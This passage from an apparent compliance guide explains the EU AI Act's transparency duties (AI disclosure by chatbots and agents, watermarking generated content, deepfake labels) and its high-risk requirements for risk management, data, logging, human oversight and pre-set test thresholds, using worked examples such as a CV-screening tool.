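This duty falls on the provider of any AI system intended to interact directly with people. Interaction means a two-way exchange, so the European Commission excludes recommender systems, translation tools and code completion. If a support agent uses AI to draft replies, then reviews and sends them, the customer is still dealing with the agent. If the software sends the replies itself, the customer must be told that they are dealing with AI, even if a supervisor could step in.

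The duty also covers AI agents that book tables, negotiate or answer email. According to the European Commission, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The provider often cannot know in advance whether the agent will deal with a person or another machine, so the agent should identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. It should also do so to its own user at each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

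The guidelines' requirement that agents name their principal goes beyond Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could contest this requirement, and some users will have good reasons not to give their names to every shop their agent contacts. An agent that always discloses that it is an AI, and names its principal unless there is a recorded reason not to, satisfies the article and departs from the guidelines only where the provider can explain why.

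No notice is necessary if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and does not accept that people will recognise a chatbot just because they know chatbots exist. Its examples of obvious AI include coding assistants available only to professional developers, internal assistants for trained staff, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. Helpdesk chatbots and robotic pets that closely resemble real animals do not qualify.

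The Commission also rules out the exception when a system is open to the public and its users include children or others to whom the AI would be less obvious. This is stricter than the article's own test, which refers to a reasonably well-informed person. But a notice takes only one line of text, so few providers will gain anything from arguing that the exception applies. A separate exception covers systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, but not systems the public uses to report crimes.

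One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A notice in the terms and conditions is not, nor is a name like "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI. The European Commission expects reminders where people are easier to mislead or may grow attached, as with health advice or AI companions. The system must also say that it is AI when a user asks or seems confused about this.

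A pass-or-fail test can check compliance with these rules. A tester reaches the system through every available route, such as the website, app and phone line, and confirms that it plainly discloses that it is an AI no later than its first reply. The tester then asks whether it is human, directly and indirectly, in each supported language, both at the start and after a long conversation in which it has played a character. A single denial that it is an AI should block the release. For an agent, the test also covers emails and calls to people who did not set it up.

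A company that sells its chatbot to other businesses should also check whether customers can turn off the notice, because the provider remains responsible whoever deploys the system. It should keep screenshots, call recordings and conversation logs as evidence, along with the version number. A provider that relies on the exception for systems that are obviously AI needs to analyse who can reach the system. Older chatbots must also carry the notice, since the grace period covered only the marking of generated content.

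### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content gives companies a second official aid for marking and labelling. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. It has one section for providers, on marking and detection, and one for deployers, on labels. It does not cover chatbot notices or emotion recognition.

According to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission concluded on 8 July that the Code adequately covers the relevant duties, and the AI Board endorsed that finding the next day. If the Commission had found the Code inadequate, it could have imposed common rules on everyone. Signatories can now rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, and authorities will focus on whether they carry those measures out. Adherence to the Code is still weaker than the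 presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives. Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) that nobody has stated that adherence is conclusive evidence.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). It lists 95 signatories for the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 for the deployers' section. Many signed both. Some signatories of the providers' section sell marking tools or models and have no marking duty themselves.

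Under the rules in the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company that signs a section of the Code must accept every commitment in it, and a senior executive must sign. A company may legally decline to sign, but it must then show by other means that its measures are adequate, and different national authorities may judge them separately. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's.

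Non-signatories therefore end up measuring themselves against the Code anyway. The main advantage of not signing is the freedom to use a different technique where the Code's fits badly, which a company with an ordinary image or text generator will seldom need. At the deployment gate, a signatory should show evidence for each commitment, and a non-signatory should show its gap analysis with a reason for every difference.

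### Marking generated content

Providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. A mark that only the provider can read does not comply. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, so the duty now applies to all such systems on the EU market.

Article 50(2) exempts assistance with standard editing, changes that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and systems that the law authorises for use against crime.

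| Content | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spelling and grammar correction; translation | Summaries; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Images | Minor cropping; red-eye removal; blurring faces | Adding or removing people or objects so that the meaning changes; swapping faces |
| Audio | Noise reduction; transcription of speech | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
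| Other output | Source code; single words and captions; messages between machines | Finished articles, images, recordings or videos for people to read, see or hear |

The Commission also accepts unmarked output in some business uses, provided that the output is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals at the provider and the deployer may see it, and safeguards keep it from spreading further. An engineering design that never leaves the factory's own systems could meet all three conditions. The transcription tool's summaries would probably not qualify, because staff can forward them to anyone. The Commission derives this exemption from proportionality, not from the text of Article 50(2), so a company that uses it relies on a non-binding interpretation and should record how it meets each condition.

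According to Paul, Weiss, the Code requires at least two layers of marking because no single technique is currently good enough. One layer can be metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content. The other can be an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words that software can find. The law firm Freshfields adds that the metadata must carry a digital signature and a time stamp, so that tampering can be detected. Fingerprinting, which stores a compact description of each output for later matching, is optional, and so is keeping a log of outputs.

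One layer is enough for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, and for generators built into closed products, such as a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave the product. Text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark. (A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

The Code also requires signatories to keep recognisable metadata when their system transforms someone else's content, as far as this is technically feasible, according to a passage quoted by IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news media. Signatories' terms of use must forbid customers from deliberately removing metadata.

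The detection tool must in principle be free. According to Paul, Weiss, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial costs may charge a reasonable fee for high-volume requests. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free access. The Code makes it optional to offer forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in content that has lost its marks, because the available tools do not yet meet the Act's quality requirements.

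By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that someone can check a suspicious image without trying each company's tool in turn. Paul, Weiss attributes this date to both the Omnibus and the Code. It probably comes from the Code alone, because the European Commission describes only one statutory transition for marking, which ended on 2 December. If so, the date is of little help to non-signatories, because Article 50(2) already requires them to make their solutions interoperable as far as technically feasible.

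Many companies build on another firm's model and rely on the marks it adds to generated content. The Commission allows this, but the provider of the finished system remains responsible for the marking. For example, an estate agent's image tool could receive a properly marked picture from the model and then lose the metadata when it shrinks the file for the web. The gate therefore has to test files as customers receive them.

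### How well marks survive, and what pass mark to set

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The European Commission defines robustness as accurate identification after common alterations and deliberate attacks, but sets no percentage. It treats technical feasibility as objective and independent of any one provider's resources, so a small company cannot argue that it lacked the engineers.

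Metadata and watermarks fail in different ways. Metadata can be very reliable while it is present, because a valid digital signature is hard to forge. But a screenshot creates a new file without it, and software that re-saves an image may drop it. A watermark is part of the content and can survive a screenshot, but cropping, compression or regeneration by another AI model can weaken it. A detector that checks for both will do better on content that has been handled in ordinary ways than one that checks for only one of them.

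Text is the hardest case, as a simplified scheme shows. Suppose that at each step a secret rule puts half of the possible tokens on a favoured list, and the generator picks from that list 60% of the time, compared with 50% in ordinary writing. A marked text of 50 tokens then has 30 favoured tokens on average, against 25 in ordinary text. Ordinary text reaches 30 by chance about one time in ten, so a count of 30 is weak evidence that a text is marked. With 200 tokens the averages are 120 and 100, and ordinary text reaches 120 only about 3 times in 1,000. It therefore makes sense to exempt very short texts.

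Editing weakens the watermark's signal. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token text and the other half keeps its full signal, the average falls from 120 to 110. Some of the watermark remains, but a detector that labelled every text that reached 110 as artificial would wrongly flag about 9% of ordinary human-written texts. Real schemes are more sophisticated but face the same trade-off between length, editing and false alarms.

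Survival rates depend on the marking scheme, the type of content and the edit, so a supplier's rate for photographs is weak evidence for drawings or speech. A single average is also misleading, because a high score on untouched files can hide complete failure after a screenshot. A provider should measure survival rates on its own output and set a separate pass threshold for each condition. The figures below are examples of company policy and have no legal status.

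| Condition | What to test | Example of a pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched output | Files exactly as a customer receives them | 99% detected | Blocking |
| Ordinary handling | Screenshots, compression, cropping, re-recorded sound, light editing of text, upload to common platforms | 90% detected for each alteration | Conditional, if the provider can show that better results are not technically feasible |
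| Deliberate removal | Metadata stripping, published attacks on watermarks, paraphrasing by another model | No worse than the previous release | Conditional, with a deadline |
| Human-made content | Photographs, recordings and writing that no AI has touched | At most 1 false alarm in 10,000 | Blocking |

The false-alarm limit needs to be strict because detectors may check far more human work than marked work. At 1 in 10,000, a platform that checks a million genuine photographs would still flag about 100 of them. But a stricter limit also makes detectors miss more marked work. In the simplified text scheme, catching 90% of marked texts at that false-alarm rate takes a little over 600 tokens, about three times the Code's threshold. A text provider may have to let its detector return "unable to tell" for shorter passages. The question of how many samples each result needs also arises for high-risk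 systems.

The provider should keep the test files, the list of alterations, the results for each type of content, and the versions of the marking tool and the detector. It should repeat the tests when it changes the model, the export format or the marking supplier. The Commission expects marking to keep up with the state of the art, so a pass from last year is not enough to approve a new release.

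### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The remaining duties fall on deployers. A business that uses emotion recognition, or sorts people into categories such as age or sex from their biometric data, must tell everyone exposed to the system that it is operating, no later than their first exposure. This includes children and people the business analyses only later, from recordings.

The Act's definition leaves out categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The Act also exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The European Commission does not require the notice to explain why the business uses the system, although data protection law may.

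A notice does not make a banned use lawful. For lawful uses, the duty to give notice requires little, but it is the Act's only protection specifically for the people these systems analyse until December 2027, when the high-risk rules that also cover emotion recognition begin to bind.

The Commission's examples are a pop-up before a video game starts and a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room. A criterion for the exhibition could be that no camera captures a face before the visitor has passed a readable sign. A tester can check this by using every entrance, including the lift and the wheelchair entrance. In an app, the tester compares when the notice appears with when the camera starts. A failure should block first use. The deployer should keep photographs of the signs, a floor plan showing what each camera covers, and recordings of the app's opening screens.

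### Labelling deepfakes

A deepfake under the Act is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must disclose that such content is artificial, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. The provider's invisible mark does not meet this requirement, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special software.

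The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist, because invented people can deceive just as effectively as depictions of real ones. A realistic face that belongs to nobody can therefore be a deepfake, as can an avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. One could object that a person who might exist is not an "existing" person, but a company that fabricates a satisfied customer would be unwise to rely on that argument in court.

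The hardest cases to classify are in advertising. A generated picture that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake, but a real car in front of a generated landscape does not, as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car. A generated scene of mice arguing about cheese is exempt because nobody would think it was real. The deployer must consider everyone who is likely to see the content, so an image that fools only children may still need a label.

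Works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that does not spoil them, such as a notice at the start of a film with a digitally de-aged actor. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies. Deepfakes need no label when the law authorises their use against crime. If a company commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer, not the company.

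The EU offers three free icons: a basic one, one for fully generated content and one for partly modified content. Using an icon is optional and does not prove compliance. According to Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), user tests showed that the basic icon worked better on every measure with a text label beside it. If the company uses an icon, it makes sense to add a label such as "voices generated with AI".

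At the gate, a tester should check the content in its published form by opening it on a phone, joining a video halfway through, and downloading and reposting it. The label has to be noticeable each time without a click, and audio-only content needs a spoken disclosure. A missing label should block publication. The deployer keeps the published file, screenshots from each channel, and a note explaining why it did or did not treat the content as a deepfake. A company that publishes hundreds of items a week can approve the workflow once and check a sample of its output each month.

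### Public-interest text and human review

Deployers must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission counts politics, public health, consumer safety, and economic or scientific developments open to public debate as such matters. Its examples include journalism and a listed company's reports to investors. The rule does not cover novels, ordinary product descriptions, internal newsletters or chatbot answers that only the user sees. Text that an AI system wrote before 2 August 2026 needs a label if the company publishes it after that date. Uses that the law authorises to fight crime are again exempt.

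Most companies will rely on the exception for human review. It requires that a person has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled its content, and that someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting grammar, approving the text at a glance or having another AI system check it does not count. The public should be able to easily find the name or function of whoever is responsible, along with contact details.

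The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. This can happen unnoticed when a publishing tool shortens an approved article or writes a new introduction for the website. The criterion should therefore be that the published text matches the approved text, apart from formatting and spelling corrections. Software can compare the two versions and hold back any article with other differences.

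Paul, Weiss notes that the Code requires documented review workflows, so a signatory needs more than an assertion that someone checked the text. A useful record includes the reviewer's name and relevant expertise, the claims and sources they checked, and the approved version with the time of approval. If the approval times show that one editor approved 60 articles in an hour, the company cannot credibly argue that anyone checked the facts, and it should label the articles or slow the process down.

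## High-risk systems: risk assessment, data and human oversight

The provider of a high-risk system needs evidence about choices it makes early in design. Article 9 covers risk management, Article 10 data, Article 12 logging and Article 14 human oversight. All four are among the postponed rules, so the criteria below are company policy until December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products. The only exception is Article 4a, on using sensitive data to look for bias, which already applies.

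The requirements may be lighter for some Annex I products. Under the Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15. In those cases, the Commission can limit the Act's own requirements. Medical device makers should check the Commission's decision before finalising their criteria.

### Risk management

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a four-step risk management process that runs for the whole life of the system. First, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Second, it estimates those risks and any from foreseeable misuse. Third, it adds risks found through monitoring after release. Fourth, it adopts measures to address the risks it has identified.

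The provider probably has to reduce the risks of misuse as well as estimate them. The step on measures mentions only the risks of intended use, but paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks from all the steps as far as technically feasible. The provider can leave out of the register any risks that it cannot reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

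The provider must first reduce risks by design as far as it can, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It cannot rely on a warning in the manual when a design change is feasible.

The table uses invented figures to work through one line of a risk register for a CV-screening tool. In the example, an employer has 200 qualified applicants a year who have taken a long career break, and the tool is tested on pairs of CVs that are identical except for the break.

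| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tool ranks qualified people lower because of a career break, and they miss the shortlist |
| Severity | Serious: a lost job opportunity, and possible sex discrimination, since many of them are women who cared for children |
| Before any measure | The break costs 18% of them their place, or 36 people a year |
| Design | Remove the feature that counts months since the last job, and retrain: 5%, or 10 people |
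| Control | A recruiter reads every application just below the cut-off without seeing its score. In trials this recovers 6 of the 10, which leaves 4 people, or 2% |
| Information | The instructions describe the weakness; the provider claims no further reduction |
| Foreseeable misuse | A busy recruiter rejects everyone below the cut-off unread, which returns the figure to 10 people, or 5% |
| Limit | At most 3%, which management set before testing |
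| Decision | Unacceptable until the software prevents bulk rejection of unread borderline applications; acceptable at 2% after that |

Without the entry on misuse, this line would have passed at 2% with a control that existed only in the instructions. The 2% also depends on recruiters recovering six people in ten. If nobody has measured that recovery rate, the provider has evidence only for 5%.

Article 9 requires that each remaining risk, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges or what level is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies writing most of the Act's standards, cover this in a draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but specifies no acceptable levels. It makes management responsible for the policy for setting those criteria.

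The provider therefore decides who may accept a risk. A sensible policy is for management to set the limits before anyone sees test results. A named person outside the project team, with the power to stop the release, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If someone could lose a job or a benefit, or have their health harmed, the named person should be a senior executive. Nobody should be able to accept a risk above the limit, but the provider can add measures to reduce it, narrow the intended purpose or cancel the release. Signing the register doesn't protect the provider under equality law, and one of the four remaining applicants could still sue.

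Someone must accept the overall risk separately because small risks add up. If ten independent weaknesses each exclude 2% of qualified applicants, together they exclude about 18%, even though each risk is within its limit. The gate blocks deployment unless every risk in the register has an estimate, a limit and an acceptance, and someone has accepted the overall risk. The evidence is the register and the test reports that support its figures.

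### Data

The European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a system, or only the test data if the system involves no training. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where deployers will use the system.

The data must be representative of the people the system will be used to assess, who may differ from the general population. Suppose a provider trained its CV tool on 50,000 applications to German firms and wants to sell it in Italy. The records contain no Italian school qualifications, and only 2% of the applicants are over 55, while the Italian customers expect 8% of theirs to be. The Act sets no limit on how large such a difference can be. The provider has to compare the two populations, explain which differences could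 change the results, and check that the test data include enough people from each group. The test thresholds have to specify how many are enough.

The provider must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and say how it can address them. If it has only a handful of Italian applications, for example, it could collect more. Excluding Italy from the system's intended purpose is cheaper than collecting more data, and often more honest than reweighting the few records it has.

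Relevance is harder to check than representativeness. A dataset can match the applicant population and still teach a system to discriminate, if it defines a good candidate as someone the employer hired. Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where the system's outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring tool learns only from the people it shortlisted last year, it has no data on how well the people it rejected would have done.

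To meet this criterion, the provider needs a record for each dataset that covers where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how the data was labelled and cleaned, what assumptions were made, how the data compares with the people the system will be used on, what bias checks were done, and what gaps remain. The release should be blocked if the test data leaves out a group the system will be used on. If the data has a known weakness, the release can be approved on the condition that the provider excludes the affected use until it has better data.

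### Using sensitive data to detect bias

EU data protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. This makes some bias checks difficult, since a provider that doesn't know applicants' religion cannot directly measure whether its tool rejects Muslims more often. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses how the Act's original exception to this ban, Article 10(5), addressed the conflict between non-discrimination and data protection law. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which keeps the conditions and applies to more companies.

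Processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must also comply with data protection law and meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the provider documents that access.
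4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Under condition 1, the provider should try other methods before it asks for sensitive data. For instance, it can change only the names on a set of CVs and see whether the ranking changes. This test shows whether names directly affect the ranking, but it can miss a tool that penalises a postcode or school common among one ethnic group. A record showing that gap justifies the request for sensitive data much better than a general statement that bias matters.

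The wording of condition 4 seems to exclude outside auditors, though one could argue that a contractor working on the provider's instructions is not another party. It is safer for the auditor to write the test and for the provider to run it and hand over only aggregate results. Because the data must be deleted, the provider cannot simply repeat the test on the same people for the next version. It can keep the test code and aggregate results, but should plan how to obtain new data.

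Providers can do many important bias checks without the exception, because sex, age and nationality are not in themselves special categories of personal data. The ordinary data protection rules apply to those checks.

According to recital 9 of the Omnibus, the exception in Article 4a applies early so that providers can prepare for Article 10. Even if no system is formally high-risk until the classification rules start, this makes little practical difference, because Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems, on the same conditions and where the possible bias is serious. These other companies may use the exception, but Article 4a does not require them to look for bias.

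A data protection officer should approve the six answers at an earlier gate, before anyone collects or opens the data, because a check just before release is too late for these conditions. At release, the approver checks the access records and either proof that the data has been deleted or a date for its deletion.

### Logging

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and follow how it operates when a deployer uses it.

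The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide for themselves which events to log.

The draft logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, offers a usable test by defining traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the released version and stayed within its intended purpose. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. A lost job opportunity arguably qualifies, since a rejected applicant may learn of a discriminatory pattern only months later. Long retention conflicts with data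 protection, so the logs should hold only the personal data needed for reconstruction.

For the CV tool, someone outside the development team could take 20 test decisions and try to reconstruct each from the logs alone: the version, input, score, cut-off, and what the recruiter saw and did. Failure on even one decision should block the release. The recruiter's action is easy to leave out of the logs because it may happen in another program, but without it the company cannot tell whether human oversight works.

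### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The right-hand column of the table lists suggested tests for each ability.

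| What the reviewer must be able to do | Test before release |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Feed in a fault, such as scores shifted by ten points, and time how long reviewers take to report it |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Plant wrong recommendations among ordinary cases |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask reviewers whether a score of 70 is a rank, a probability or a share of the job requirements |
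| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Change 20 outputs and check that each change reaches the final decision |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Stop it halfway through a batch and check that no rejection goes out and that unfinished cases go to a person |

When a remote biometric identification system produces a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum uses where they consider it disproportionate. The provider should check that one person with two accounts cannot complete both verifications.

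It is unclear whether a provider complies with Article 14 if the oversight features work but reviewers miss most errors. The article requires oversight to be effective and to aim at preventing or minimising risks, although a provider could argue that suitable features and instructions are enough because the article also refers to enabling people to oversee the system. Article 9 provides a more practical reason to measure the effect of oversight, because a provider that lists a human check as a control in its risk register needs evidence of how much risk that check removes.

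### Experiments on human oversight

The experiment closest to the Annex III uses comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could keep or repay borrowed money. Each professional saw 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

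Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

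Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the biased one. They favoured women when deciding alone. That preference disappeared when the advice was fair and became a preference for men when it was biased. Bias by nationality persisted even with fair advice.

Participants often went against the models' advice, but its bias still shifted their choices. When a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence of good oversight, and a company that checks only how often staff disagree with its tool could miss this bias.

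In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance, monitoring outcomes continuously, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

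The experiment paid reviewers for picking strong performers, not for preventing discrimination, and most would have earned more by following either model. Participants also questioned which characteristics the researchers had chosen and how the recommendations looked. The results are good evidence that adding a person to a biased system does not by itself remove the bias, but weak evidence about what well-trained reviewers with different incentives could do.

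In a newer University of Washington experiment, people choosing job candidates also tended to mirror the bias in AI advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four trials, the first without AI advice and the others with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, with names and memberships that signalled race. The team simulated the advice to control its bias, which it based on an earlier study of three common AI systems. Bias in participants' choices fell by 13% when they first took a test of their own unconscious associations, so such preparation helps somewhat but does not replace fixing the system.

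### Testing the reviewer and the system together

These results suggest a criterion based on the decisions that people and the system reach together. The provider recruits reviewers who resemble those who will do the job, and gives them the planned training, the real interface and a realistic amount of time for each case. The cases have known answers, and some contain planted errors that disadvantage a particular group. Other reviewers decide the same cases without the system. The provider then compares the system alone, the people alone and the two together, overall and for each group.

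Simple arithmetic shows why it must count more than the errors reviewers catch. Suppose the tool gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of those errors, but also wrongly change 5% of the 900 correct results, which creates 45 new ones. The total rises from 100 to 105. In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and *w* the share of correct outputs that they spoil, review reduces errors only when

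*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *w*.

To reduce total errors when a system has a 10% error rate, reviewers must correct its errors at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil correct results. The required ratio rises as the system improves, reaching 49 at a 2% error rate. This calculation treats all errors as equal, so a company that considers a wrongful rejection worse than an unnecessary interview should give wrongful rejections more weight.

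The release should stop if the system and its reviewers together produce more harm than the system alone, or widen the gap between groups beyond the limit in the risk register. If reviewers catch fewer errors than assumed in the register but the remaining risk is within its limit, the release can go ahead on condition that reviewers are better trained by a set date. For the CV tool, the assumption to check is that recruiters recover six in ten of the borderline applicants.

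One round of such tests with 20 reviewers, 50 cases each and three minutes a case takes 50 hours of staff time, or 100 with the comparison group. Reviewers also differ between customers, so a result from one customer may not apply to another. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with tests on people, which take a lot of resources. The expense is reasonable for a tool that screens thousands of applicants, but less so for one with a handful of users. Because Article 14 requires proportionate measures, a provider could test one typical setting and repeat the test when the interface, the training or the type of reviewer changes.

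The tests are also artificial. Reviewers know that someone is watching, and planted errors are usually more common than real ones, so reviewers probably look harder than they would in everyday work. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. After release, the deployer can add a few fictitious applicants to the normal workload, which gives a more realistic result without putting a real person's application at risk.

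### The draft European standards

None of the standards for these four articles is final, since only the quality management standard has been published. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the current numbers and titles.

| Draft | Subject | Article | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft of May 2026, sent for enquiry |
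| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | German public enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |

During an enquiry, national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives the date for human oversight. Companies should check the part number when they cite this series, because logging, transparency and human oversight now have separate parts, but the risk management draft still refers to prEN 18229-1 as covering all three.

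The data and bias drafts appear to be the furthest behind. A June 2025 outline by Davenport, the working group's convenor, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* covers the governance, annotation, release, maintenance and retirement of datasets, as well as deliberately corrupted data. It also includes the "semantic independence" of test data, presumably so that test cases do not just reword training cases. The bias draft is wider than Article 10's rules on datasets. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* describes the draft's scope as including bias from the algorithm's design, which a provider could miss if it inspected only its data.

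An international standard for logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is also in preparation, and the European draft relies on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached the final draft stage.

European standards bodies can now publish a draft without a formal vote if its enquiry ends positively, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This may speed up the European drafts, but comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, so the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN lists a publication date of 30 May 2027 for the logging standard, about six months before the Annex III rules start. The EU must still cite the standard in the Official Journal after it is published. A provider can use the drafts as checklists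 now if it records the version of each and later compares its criteria with the final text.

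## High-risk systems: setting and passing test thresholds

The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release and decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. Article 9(8), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity the test measures, such as the share of qualified applicants a CV tool rejects. A threshold is the worst value at which the provider will still release the system. Under Article 9(6), the tests must also help the provider choose its risk management measures and show that the system performs consistently.

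Article 15 adds that a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout its life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, the article has the same postponed start dates as the other high-risk requirements, so until then companies choose every threshold below themselves.

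Neither article sets a numerical threshold. Under Article 15(2), the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but no harmonised standard on accuracy exists yet. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Software would then calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, without access to the model's internals. The Act doesn't assign any authority to set that probability, so the provider has to set it.

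*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that most providers may also assess their own conformity, so the same company can choose the threshold, run the test and judge the result. The requirement to set thresholds in advance is the main protection against choosing one that fits the results. A deployment gate can enforce this requirement by blocking any system unless its approved test plan is dated before the first run on the test data.

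### Where a threshold can come from

The current human process is often the best starting point for setting a threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "non-inferiority" tests among the methods for comparing a new system with the old process. The new system passes if the data rule out its being worse by more than a margin set beforehand. Suppose recruiters working alone reject 12% of qualified applicants and the tool rejects 11%, each measured on 1,000 people, and management allows the tool to be at most 2 percentage points worse. The tool passes because, at 95% confidence, it is at most about 1.3 points worse than the recruiters, though the data do not show that it is better.

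This method works only if the current process is acceptable. If a provider's customers already discriminate, the provider can't justify a tool by showing that it discriminates as much as they do.

The harm each type of error causes also matters, and a single accuracy figure does not show it. In the invented example below, 200 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the company is choosing between two cut-off scores.

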